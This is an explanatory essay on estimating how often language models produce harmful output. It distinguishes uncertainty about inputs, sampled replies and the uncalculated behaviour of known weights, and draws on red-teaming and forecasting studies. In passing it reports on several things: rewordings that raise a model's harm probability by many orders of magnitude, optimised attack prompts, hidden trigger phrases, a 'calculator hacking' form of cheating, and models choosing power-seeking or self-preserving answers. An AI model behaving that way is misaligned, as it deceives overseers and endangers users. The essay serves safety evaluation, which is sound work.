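# Uncertainty about a neural network's inputs and uncertainty about its responses

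## A fixed network, its inputs and its harm rate

The sentence "this model has a one-in-a-million chance of harmful output" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify what is random. It may mean that about one in a million queries from the model's users gets a harmful answer. It may mean that someone who sends one particular query a million times will get about one harmful answer. Or the figure may be how strongly the speaker suspects a fault in some part of the model's behaviour that nobody has checked. Each claim needs different evidence, and the first can easily be true of a model when the second is false.

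Researchers sometimes apply the phrase "one in a million" to a query rather than to the model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write that a developer who expects a million queries has to reckon with a "one-in-a-million query", meaning one so likely to bring out the bad behaviour that only one in a million is as bad. Such a query is rare, but harm may be quite likely once it arrives. Small rates matter because models in public use answer so many queries. Tests may cover thousands of examples, according to Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, while a deployed model might process billions of queries a day. At one harmful answer per million queries, a billion queries produce about a thousand harmful answers.

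### Weights, inputs and a detector

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs another list of numbers. The weights are the multipliers. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, a policy paper on openly published models, describes them as the numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to what the developers want. A fixed network is one whose weights are known and no longer change. The same inputs therefore give the same outputs, just as 7 × 8 is always 56.

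A language model's input is text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and its output is a score for every token that could come next. Companies do keep the weights fixed. For example, Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees that each model ID, the full identifier that a programmer puts in a request, refers to one set of weights for as long as the ID exists. The guarantee does not cover the shorter aliases that some earlier models also have, which point to the most recent dated version. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change even under one ID, so a claim about the fixed network does not cover the whole product.

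An input distribution, written D, gives the probabilities with which different inputs reach the network in a stated setting. The network's weights do not determine D. Researchers can sometimes specify D completely. Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) defines eight distributions as recipes for random tokens. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters, and another begins with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continues in capitals and punctuation. Nobody can do this for what a chatbot's users will type next month. D can also describe the inputs from a red team, a group that tries to provoke bad behaviour. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* treats a red team as a process for producing inputs and considers the probability that it produces a catastrophic one. For the same network, that probability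 can be very different when the inputs come from ordinary customers.

Harm also needs a definition precise enough for a computer to apply. A harm detector, C, takes an output and returns 1 if it counts as harmful and 0 if not. The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with an imagined engineering assistant that suggests an action for each project description, and a "catastrophe detector" that checks the action for large-scale harm. Real detectors are cruder. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model give each answer one of five scores from 0 to 1, and counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. In one test, Jones and colleagues counted an answer as useful instructions for making a dangerous substance if it contained a certain keyword.

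Any harm rate is therefore the rate at which the detector returns 1. Lowering the cut-off on the judge's scores from 0.75 to 0.5 can raise that rate even though the network hasn't changed. Detectors also make mistakes. The Alignment Research Center expects to use a weaker, trusted AI system as the detector for a stronger one, and concedes that the weaker system might miss harmful actions it cannot recognise and might flag harmless ones.

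The network M, the input distribution D and the detector C together determine a single harm rate, which Wu and Hilton write as the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x is drawn from D. This number may be very hard to compute, but it is as definite as the number of primes below a billion.

### Temperature and the seed

A chatbot with a fixed network can still give different answers to the same question, mostly because each token is picked at random after the network has produced its scores. Separate software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick the token, which is added to the text before the cycle repeats.

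Temperature, written T, controls how random the choice of token is. As a teaching page from the University of New Mexico explains, the software divides every score by T before converting the scores into probabilities. For token i with score z_i, the probability is exp(z_i / T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j. If there are only two candidate tokens, with scores 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.98 at T = 0.5, 0.88 at T = 1 and 0.73 at T = 2. At T = 0, by convention, the software always picks the token with the highest score.

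Drawing the next token is also arithmetic. A computer usually gets its "random" numbers from a generator that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always yields the same sequence. *DiFR* (2025) describes the method that most current serving software uses. The software generates a noise value for each candidate token from the seed, multiplies it by T, adds it to the token's score, and takes the token with the highest total. The noise follows a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, so that each token is chosen with exactly the probability given by the formula above. With the seed fixed, this step has only one possible result. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) treats the next token as a deterministic function of the prompt, the model and some outside noise.

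So the full function is M(x, s), with x for the input and s for the seed. The per-input harm probability, h(x), is the probability that one given input yields a harmful output, which comes to the share of seeds for which C(M(x, s)) = 1 if all seeds are equally likely. When T = 0 the seed makes no difference and h(x) is either 0 or 1. The harm rate, r(D), is the average of h(x) over inputs that follow D:

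r(D) = E[h(x)] for x drawn from D, or written out, the sum over all inputs x of D(x) × h(x).

Because r is an average, two networks can have the same r but fail in different ways. If 99% of queries have h = 0 and the other 1% have h = 1/10,000, r is one in a million. It is also one in a million if one query in a million has h = 1 and the rest have h = 0. The first network occasionally gives a bad answer to a common kind of question, while the second always fails on a very rare one.

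Angell and colleagues call h(x) the "query-risk", and Jones and colleagues call it the "elicitation probability". *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) defines much the same quantity and says that computing it exactly is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a reply of only ten tokens can take about 10^47 forms. Researchers therefore estimate h(x), most simply by sampling many replies to the same input.

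Angell and colleagues did this with 313 harmful requests from a standard test set. When they took one answer per request, choosing the top-scoring token at every step, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 answers per request at T = 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Phi-4, another small model, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%. Each model's weights were the same in both runs. For many of these requests, h(x) is 0 at T = 0 and small but positive at T = 1, so any reported value of h(x) has to include the temperature.

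The wording of the input matters just as much. For one question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, the same researchers estimated Phi-4's harm probability at 9.3 × 10^-7, close to one in a million. They then had another model rephrase the question 25 times, with no attempt at trickery, and the estimate for the worst rewording was 0.19. A one-in-a-million figure that is accurate for the original wording would therefore be too low by a factor of about 200,000 for that rewording.

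The query x and the seed s can be treated as one longer input, (x, s). The function from this input to harm (1) or no harm (0) is again deterministic, so all the randomness is in the input. If the seed does not depend on the query, r(D) is the probability of drawing a pair with value 1.

Commercial services complicate this, because the inputs that determine a response can include other users' traffic. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which the company's researchers sent a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at T = 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because the server handles requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on traffic. Batch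 size affects the order in which the server adds numbers. Since computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which can change the choice between two nearly tied tokens. After the researchers rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers matched.

The load on the server was, in effect, one more input, and the user could not see it. The hardware is another input. In *EigenAI* (2026), 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of chip agreed exactly, while changing the chip type shifted the scores by around 10^-7. Microsoft warns customers that setting a seed still does not guarantee identical results. Some services also do not let the user switch sampling off. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a model of October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that setting the temperature in a request can return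 an error. One can still treat such a system as a fixed function, but only by counting the seed, the batch and the machine among its inputs.

### A network with 20 input bits

A very small network makes the definitions easier to handle. It takes 20 bits, so it has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible inputs. It uses no sampling. Exactly one input gives a harmful output.

One artificial neuron is enough to build it. If the harmful input has eleven 1s and nine 0s, the neuron has a weight of +1 at each position where that input has a 1 and −1 at each position where it has a 0. For any incoming string, the neuron adds up the weights at the positions that hold a 1 and produces the harmful output only if the total reaches 11. A missing or extra 1 lowers the total, so no other string reaches 11. Anyone can read the harmful input off these 20 weights, but another network could compute the same function through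 many tangled layers, and a person with all its weights might have no idea which input was harmful.

With the weights fixed, r(D) for this network can be anything from 0 to 1 depending on D, because it is the probability that D gives to the one harmful input. If all inputs are equally likely, r(D) is 1/1,048,576, or about one in a million. It is 0 if the harmful input never arrives and 1 if it is the only input that arrives. If a device always sets the first ten bits to the same values and leaves the other ten uniformly random, r(D) is 1/1,024 when the fixed bits match those of the harmful input and 0 when any of them differs.

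The same network can illustrate what a seed does if we treat the first ten bits as the user's prompt and the last ten as the seed. There are now 1,024 prompts. For 1,023 of them h(x) = 0, and for the remaining one h(x) = 1/1,024, since only one seed in 1,024 completes the harmful string. With uniform prompts and seeds, the average is 1/1,024 × 1/1,024 = 1/1,048,576, the same as before, because only the label on ten of the bits has changed.

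Two engineers could both say that this network has a one-in-a-million chance of harm on its next query, but for different reasons. The first knows which input is harmful and will produce the query by tossing 20 fair coins. The second knows that the query will be twenty 0s and that exactly one input is harmful, and has the weights of the tangled version but has not run them. With no reason to suspect one input more than another, the second engineer also arrives at 1/1,048,576, even though r(D) must be 0 or 1 because the query is fixed. The first engineer has empirical uncertainty, which can be removed by observing the world, in this case by watching the coins land. The second has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the result of a fully specified computation that nobody has carried out, and running the network once would remove it.

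The two engineers' figures may also be different kinds of probability. A credence is a person's degree of belief, expressed as a probability, and both figures are credences. A frequency is the share of cases in a stated class in which something happens. The first engineer's figure is also the share of harmful strings among all strings of 20 bits, and roughly the share of harmful outputs in a long enough run of coin-tossed queries. In the second engineer's setting, no run of queries has a one-in-a-million share of harmful outputs, because every query is the same. A chance is a probability that belongs to the physical set-up and not to anyone's state of knowledge. If coin tosses have chances, the first engineer's figure is also a chance. Before relying on a figure like "one in a million", then, a listener needs to know what the speaker is unsure of and what kind of probability the figure is.

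## Uncertainty about which inputs arrive and which outputs are drawn

The engineer who tossed 20 fair coins didn't know which input would come next, but knew the input distribution D exactly, and the network gave only one output for each input. With a chatbot, nobody knows the next query or the probabilities of different queries, and the same query can get many different replies. All of this is empirical uncertainty, but the operator needs different observations to remove each part, and the parts differ in how much they matter once traffic is heavy.

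### The next query and the distribution behind it

Suppose the operator knows D, the harm rate r(D) is exactly one in a million, and a million independent queries arrive each day. The expected number of harmful replies is one a day, but the actual number varies. The probability of none is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37%, so the probability of at least one is about 63%. The probability of exactly one is about 37%, and of two or more about 26%. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues equate the probability of at least one harmful reply with the expected count of one, but the two are close only when the expected count is far below one.

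Studying past queries would not help the operator predict whether tomorrow will be a bad day, because the queries are independent and the operator already knows D. But heavier traffic makes the total more predictable relative to its size. For a billion queries, the expected number of harmful replies is 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 32, so the total will almost certainly fall between 900 and 1,100.

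Uncertainty about D does not average out in this way. A network might give harmful replies to 1 in 10,000 tax questions and to no other queries. If tax questions make up 1% of traffic, r is one in a million. If a filing deadline raises their share to 10%, r is one in 100,000, and a billion queries produce about 10,000 harmful replies instead of 1,000, even though the weights haven't changed. An operator who doesn't know which share to expect is uncertain about the total by a factor of ten, however many queries arrive.

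Changing D by moving a share δ of the traffic from some inputs to others changes r by at most δ, because h(x) lies between 0 and 1. This limit helps support a claim that r is below 5%, but does little to support a one-in-a-million claim. If just 0.1% of traffic moves to new kinds of question, the limit still allows r to rise to 0.001, a thousand times the claimed rate. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) prove a related result in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. However close two input distributions are on two standard measures of distance, the risk scores of their worst inputs can differ by any amount once enough queries arrive.

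The most direct evidence about D is a log of what users have already sent. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested how well such logs help predict a new model's behaviour, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They cut off conversations with an older model after a user's message and had the model awaiting release write the next reply. Automatic graders counted how many replies showed each of 20 kinds of bad behaviour. After the release, the researchers ran the same graders on real traffic. Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

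The researchers also measured how much of the error came from changes in the inputs. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from the period of its predecessor, GPT-5.2, and then conversations from its own period, using the same test environment for both. If changed inputs had been the only source of error, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, and part of that may come from GPT-5.2's earlier replies, which stayed in the older conversations. Differences between the test environment and the live product led to much larger errors. For one form of cheating, which they call "calculator hacking", the researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and later found 35.2.

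This is encouraging for behaviours that occur at least a few times per 100,000 turns. It is weaker support for a one-in-a-million claim, since the researchers set their threshold for detecting a new misbehaviour at about 0.003%, or 30 in a million. They also analysed conversations only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and left out business accounts, requests from other companies' software and conversations with attached files. D may be quite different in the excluded traffic.

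Williams and colleagues found that using the most recent logged conversations reduced the error from changed inputs, although logs from a longer period cover more topics and are less affected by the season. For a new product, which has no logs, Jones and colleagues suggest a beta test with a small group of users before general release, but they note that this cannot show how queries will change later. Outside researchers usually have neither source because, as OpenAI points out, companies keep users' conversations private. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their exercise with WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and got weaker but still informative forecasts.

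Even a perfectly random sample of traffic can miss a rare kind of query. If one query in 100,000 is of a certain kind, a log of 100,000 queries has a 37% chance of containing none, and a log needs about 300,000 queries to have a 95% chance of containing at least one. Logs also lack questions that arise only later, such as those about a law that parliament has not passed yet.

### The reply drawn for a given query

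If 10 out of 10,000 replies to the same query are harmful, the estimate of h(x) is 0.001, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. If none of the 10,000 is harmful, h(x) could still be as high as 0.0003. These counts give no information about D, because they don't depend on how often the query arrives.

Researchers can isolate the variation in outputs by keeping the input fixed. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) gave a small story-writing model a fixed prompt and estimated how often it produced very hard-to-read text. Any difference between two of its stories came from the random choice of tokens. Wu and Hilton, in their study of rare outputs, instead varied only the input and always took the top-scoring token.

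Angell and colleagues looked at many inputs and many outputs for each. Their test with 313 harmful requests covered five small models in all.

| Model | Requests answered harmfully, single top-scoring reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

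The number of draws can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers drew fewer than about 1,000 replies per request, but to more requests when they drew more.

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply in 10,000 draws, not the share of replies that were harmful. A request with h(x) = 1/10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted, so the right-hand column is roughly the share of requests whose harm probability is above one in 10,000. The two columns also differ in temperature, so the number of draws doesn't explain the whole increase.

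Mistakes by the automatic judge could also inflate the right-hand column, and Angell and colleagues accept that such judges are fallible. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" reply for 63% of perfectly safe requests. But if the judge wrongly flagged replies at the same rate for every model, that rate could be no higher than about one in 50,000, because a higher rate would have caused more than 17.9% of Olmo-3-7B's requests to count. Mistakes at that rate would explain only a small part of the 74.0%. The judge might, however, make more mistakes on some models' replies than on others'.

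The rewordings of the question about xenophobic attitudes came from a larger test, in which the model Grok-3 reworded 309 of the requests 25 times each (it refused to reword the other four). Drawing 10,000 replies to each of the 7,725 texts would have meant 77 million replies per model, so the test used importance sampling, a shortcut that draws replies from a deliberately less safe version of the model and corrects for the difference. Rewording often changed h(x) by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5.0 × 10^-12 in the original wording and 1.5 × 10^-3 in the worst rewording, a factor of 300 million. For the question about xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.3 × 10^-7 to 0.28.

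These examples compare the original with the worst of 25 rewordings, so a typical rewording changes h(x) by less. Nobody can check a value like 5.0 × 10^-12 by plain sampling. The high estimates are easier to trust, because the researchers confirmed that plain sampling from the apparently riskiest wordings gave harmful replies after fewer draws.

These results don't give a harm rate for ordinary customers, because the requests came from a test set of harmful requests and the study has no estimate of how often real users send similar ones. Angell and colleagues say that a realistic model of ordinary users' prompts would be a valuable extension.

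### Two networks with a harm rate of 1%

Suppose network A always gives a harmful reply to 1 query in 100 and never to the others, while network B has a 1% chance of giving a harmful reply to any query. Both have a harm rate of 1%. If a tester sends 10,000 different queries and takes one reply to each, about 100 replies will be harmful in either case, and the tester can't tell from the count which network produced them.

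The difference affects how many users see harmful replies. Suppose many people each pick a question at random and ask it 100 times. With network A, 1% of them get 100 harmful replies and the rest get none, while with network B, 63% get at least one. A filter that recognised the bad queries would remove all the harm from network A, but it would not help with network B, where no query is worse than any other. For network B, detecting a harmful reply and drawing another would usually be enough.

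The law of total variance separates the two sources of variation. Let Y be 1 if a reply is harmful and 0 if not. Then:

Var(Y) = Var_x[h(x)] + E_x[h(x) × (1 − h(x))]

The first term is the variance of h(x) across inputs. The second is the variance from differing replies to the same input, averaged over inputs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them "data variance" and "prediction variance" and uses them to analyse ordinary tests of whether models answer correctly. The two terms always sum to r × (1 − r), which is 0.0099 when r is 1%. The table adds a network C, which fails half the time on 2% of queries and never on the rest.

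| Network | Variance across inputs | Variance across outputs | Probability that two replies to one query are both harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0099 | 0 | 0.01 |
| B | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| C | 0.0049 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |

Two replies per query are enough to tell the networks apart. The probability that both are harmful is the average of h(x)², and subtracting r² gives the variance of h(x) across inputs. If the tester sends 10,000 queries and takes two replies to each, the expected number of queries where both replies are harmful is 100 for network A, 1 for network B and 50 for network C.

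With more replies per query, the variance of each query's average reply overstates the variance across inputs, because the averages also differ by chance. For network B with ten replies per query, the averages have a variance of about 0.001 even though h(x) is the same everywhere. Wang corrects for this by subtracting the average variance within queries divided by K − 1, where K is the number of replies per query. When Wang compared two models on mathematics problems with five answers each, omitting this correction caused an error of about 70%, even with 2,000 data points.

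The split also depends on the temperature. Wang compared pairs of models on a test of reasoning about computer code. At a temperature of 0.2, most of the variance came from differences between questions, and at 0.8 most came from the random choice of tokens. The total variance stayed about the same. The same arithmetic applies to harm, but the sizes of the two parts may differ because Wang's data concern right and wrong answers.

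When harm is rare, a tester can save replies by sending each query once and repeating only those that failed. Among queries that failed once, the average h(x) is the average of h(x)² over all queries, divided by r. This is 1 for network A, 0.01 for network B and 0.5 for network C. If the harm rate is one in a million, finding the first failure takes about a million replies. Repeating that query 100 more times adds very little to the total and shows whether it fails nearly always or almost never.

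### Forecasting the worst query from a small test

A developer often has a few hundred or thousand test queries and wants to know what will happen with many times more. Counting harmful replies is no help if there aren't any. Jones and colleagues instead use h(x), their "elicitation probability", for every test query, because it can show how close a query came to producing harm even when every sampled reply was safe. They define three measures of risk for n queries x_1 to x_n:

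Worst-query risk = the largest of h(x_1), …, h(x_n)

Behaviour frequency = the share of queries in D with h(x) above a threshold τ

Aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − h(x_1)) × … × (1 − h(x_n))

The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful reply when each query gets one reply. For 1,000 random queries, it is almost 1 for both network A and network B. Averaged over all possible sets of n independent queries, it equals 1 − (1 − r)^n, which depends only on n and the harm rate r. The other two measures differ between the networks. The worst-query risk is almost certain to be 1 for A and is always 0.01 for B, and with τ = 0.5 the behaviour frequency is 1% for A and 0 for B.

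The method relies on the upper tail of h(x), meaning its values for the riskiest queries. Jones and colleagues write Q(n) for the level that h(x) reaches in only one query out of n. A test of 900 queries is too small to measure Q(90,000) directly, so they extrapolate. They convert each h(x) into a score, −log(−log h(x)), which spreads out very small probabilities. For each of the ten highest scores, they record the share of test queries that scored at least that high. Then they fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of that share, extend the line to a share of one in n, and convert the score there back into a probability.

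For example, suppose the line passes through a score of −2 for one query in 100 and −1.5 for one in 1,000, which correspond to harm probabilities of about 0.0006 and 0.011. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.5 to the score, so the forecast is −1 for one query in 10,000 (a probability of 0.066) and −0.5 for one in 100,000 (0.19). A developer whose test found no query with a harm probability much above 1% would then expect a query with a probability near 20% among 100,000 queries.

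The case for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For a wide range of distributions, the distribution of the maximum of many draws approaches one of three standard forms. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share is nearly a straight line in the tail. The theory doesn't guarantee that a language model's scores belong to the Gumbel case. Jones and colleagues support this assumption by analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training, and then test the forecasts directly.

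The main test used 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. To save computing time, most experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a key word within it. The researchers then split the queries at random into small test sets and large "deployment" sets. Of the misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

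Across all the sizes tested, the forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was smaller, between 1.2 and 1.5 powers of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of just the highest, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and was too low 72% of the time.

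The straight line did better on behaviour frequency, with an average error of about 0.8 powers of ten against more than 3 for the bell curve. It also did better on aggregate risk, with an error of 1.3 against 2.5. Aggregate risk could be high even when no single query was likely to succeed, because many small probabilities added up.

A particular sentence is a poor stand-in for harm, since a model can word the same instructions in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 or 500 replies to each of 10,000 queries and looked for the key word anywhere in the reply. The average error in worst-query risk was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, partly because the probabilities were much larger and left less room for big errors on that scale. When no test query had an h(x) above 0.5 but some deployment query did, the forecast correctly predicted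 this 75% of the time.

The researchers also tested a setting in which no one was seeking harmful information. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was under each one to pick a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error in the largest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. They note that choices in a short artificial quiz may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

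Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast with their own estimates of h(x). If F(τ) is the share of queries with h(x) at or below τ, the probability that at least one of n independent queries has h(x) above τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. They estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests, and their predictions for the other 70% were close. But if they assigned each rewording to a part separately, as their description suggests, nearly every original request had versions in both parts. The test would then show that the method works for new wordings of requests already used to estimate F, which is easier than making predictions for new requests.

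All these forecasts assume the same D for test queries and deployment queries. Jones and colleagues state this assumption, and their experiments satisfy it because they used one set of instructions to generate both groups. They did not study changes in D. They hope that past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk, but expect exceptions when people use a model in new ways or when adversaries adapt their queries to it.

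### When the tail does not follow the line

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the same method on real prompts from WildChat that were labeled "toxic", using the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word as h(x). The forecast of the highest deployment score was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example with 250 test prompts and 2,050 deployment prompts, it was too low by a factor of about 60. They chose that example to illustrate a large error, so it is not typical, but it shows that an error this large can occur with only about eight times as many deployment prompts as test prompts.

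Part of the forecast error comes from chance variation in the ten highest test scores. Schwarzer and Niekum show that this variation usually raises the forecast, which may help explain why only 34% of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low. Another part comes from the shape of the tail. The forecast is too low if the scores of increasingly rare queries rise faster than a straight line, and too high if they rise more slowly.

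The most worrying error occurs when the test set contains no examples of a rare, risky kind of query. In one of their experiments, optimised attack prompts made up 0.32% of the queries. A random test set of 44 has about an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment set of 891 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, its ten highest scores all come from the milder prompts, and the line describes only those. Both sets are drawn from the same D, so even perfectly representative sampling doesn't prevent this error. Only a larger test set, or knowledge of the missing kind of query from another source, can prevent it.

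Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to retrain the model until its tail follows the line. In a game where the model had to guard a password, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But retraining changes the weights, so it produces a more predictable network without improving the forecast for the old one.

One could instead estimate the shape of the tail from the data, but Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, found that this is easy to get wrong. The usual measure of shape is the tail index, ξ, which is estimated from the scores above a high threshold. When ξ is 0, the number of cases above a given score falls by the same factor with each equal step up in score, as in the straight-line method. When ξ is positive, very high scores are more common than that, and when it is negative, the scores have an upper limit.

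To test whether models with similar average toxicity differed in ξ, Zhou gave 30,000 prompts to each of four models, took one reply per prompt, and used a classifier to score the replies for toxicity. Zhou set the criteria for a real difference before the full run and used them to identify three false results. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise ξ by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The pilot had passed a standard check of how well the curve fitted the data.

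Another false result came from the scoring scale. The classifier's scores can't go above 1, and the scores of clearly toxic replies piled up just below that limit, which distorted the estimates of ξ. For one model, the estimate was 1.21 when Zhou used the top 5% of scores and −1.01 with the top 1%. After Zhou converted the scores to a scale without limits, the estimates for the top 1% were between −0.18 and 0 for all four models. The remaining false result was a difference between two models that appeared when Zhou used the top 3% of scores, but not with the top 1%, 2%, 4% or 5%.

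Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ takes about 1,570 scores above the threshold for each model, or roughly 31,400 prompts if the threshold is the top 5%. By the same formula, ten scores would leave a standard error of about 0.3 in ξ, though the formula is meant for larger samples. An error of that size greatly changes a forecast that extrapolates from the threshold to cases 100 times rarer. Measured in units of the tail's scale, the forecast score is 4.6 above the threshold if ξ is 0, 9.9 if ξ is 0.3, and 2.5 if ξ is −0.3. Ten scores therefore can't establish the shape of the tail, and Jones and colleagues' method works with ten only because it assumes the shape in advance.

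Zhou's corrected estimates are fairly close to 0, the value that Jones and colleagues assume, but they support that assumption only indirectly. Zhou studied one set of prompts and took a single reply to each, so a high score could come from a risky prompt or from an unlucky draw. Jones and colleagues extrapolate h(x), which already averages over the draws. Testing their assumption about the tail of h(x) would require estimating h(x) for tens of thousands of prompts, either by sampling many replies to each or by calculating the probabilities directly.

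## Uncertainty about what known weights will do

An operator with a complete description of D and every weight needs only arithmetic to find the harm rate r(D), but there may be far too much arithmetic to do. The 20-bit network has about a million inputs, and a laptop could run them all. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10^470 forms, and no computer will ever run more than a tiny fraction of them.

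Anyone with the weights, the input and the seed can find a single output by running the network once, but they may only ever be able to estimate r(D). If they run the network on a million inputs drawn from D and find no harmful output, r(D) could still be as high as three in a million. Each run carries out a small part of a calculation whose answer was already fixed, even though the sampling resembles an experiment.

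*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses an unseen coin toss as an example of empirical uncertainty and a distant digit of π as an example of logical uncertainty. You can work out the digit by thinking, but not how the coin landed.

### The mathematician and the clerk

Two imaginary people, a mathematician and a clerk, can help distinguish these uncertainties. Both have the network's weights and accept the same harm detector. The mathematician can do any calculation instantly but hasn't seen any of tomorrow's queries. The clerk has a list of all of tomorrow's million queries, with the seed for each, but can't run the network.

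The mathematician knows h(x) for every possible query, and therefore knows r(D) exactly for any fully specified D, but doesn't know which queries users will send. If r(D) is one in a million and users send a million independent queries tomorrow, the mathematician still gives a 63% probability to at least one harmful reply, and further calculation wouldn't change that figure.

The clerk knows every word that users will send, so learning more about the users wouldn't help. The list and the weights already determine how many replies will be harmful, but the clerk can't tell whether the number is zero or ten thousand. Given the list, the mathematician can work out the exact number.

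| Question | Mathematician | Clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Will anyone ask about tax tomorrow? | Knows | Knows |
| Is the reply to a particular query with a particular seed harmful? | Knows | Doesn't know |
| What is r(D) for a D written out in full? | Knows | Doesn't know |
| What is r(D) for next year's users? | Doesn't know | Doesn't know |
| How many of tomorrow's replies will be harmful? | Doesn't know | Doesn't know |

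The clerk can tell whether anyone will ask about tax by looking at the list. The mathematician can answer that question only because at least one of a million users is almost certain to ask about tax. The mathematician can't tell how many will ask about it or which query will come first. Neither of them has D for next year's users, and the clerk also lacks the calculation.

One can classify an unknown by asking whether unlimited calculation from the weights would settle it. This test is useful because some logical questions sound empirical. For example, the mathematician could work out from the weights alone whether a model has a hidden trigger phrase that makes it misbehave. Whether anyone will type the phrase is an empirical question, which the clerk could answer for tomorrow. Real operators resemble both people in part, since they have some logs and some computing power, and Garrabrant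 and colleagues note that people usually face a mix of the two uncertainties.

### Logical omniscience

Standard probability theory can describe the mathematician's uncertainty but not the clerk's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives three axioms. No probability is negative, every logical truth has probability 1, and if A and B are logically incompatible, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. It follows that if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A:

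P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) ≥ P(A)

Let A be everything the clerk knows about one query, namely the weights, the input, the seed and the rules for running the network. Let B be the statement that the reply is harmful. A implies B if the reply is harmful and implies that B is false if the reply is harmless, so a clerk who is certain of A must give B a probability of 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A credence of one in a million breaks the probability axioms in both cases.

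A network's output follows from its weights and input by elementary logic, although the number of steps is enormous. The calculations are arithmetic, but a computer stores the weights and the input as finite strings of bits and does all its sums with logic gates.

Philosophers call this demand logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfect probabilistic reasoner has to be as sure of that as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. The axioms rule out what *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls uncertainty about the consequences of one's beliefs.

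### Good, Hacking and Gaifman

The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950. In a 1977 paper on computer chess, Good wrote of "dynamic probability", meaning a probability that can change through thinking, without new evidence. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from a given position, but a player who looks five moves further ahead may sensibly revise an estimate of White's chances. Similarly, the clerk's credence could change if someone worked through the first ten layers of the network. Good's idea allows for such changes but doesn't determine the clerk's initial credence.

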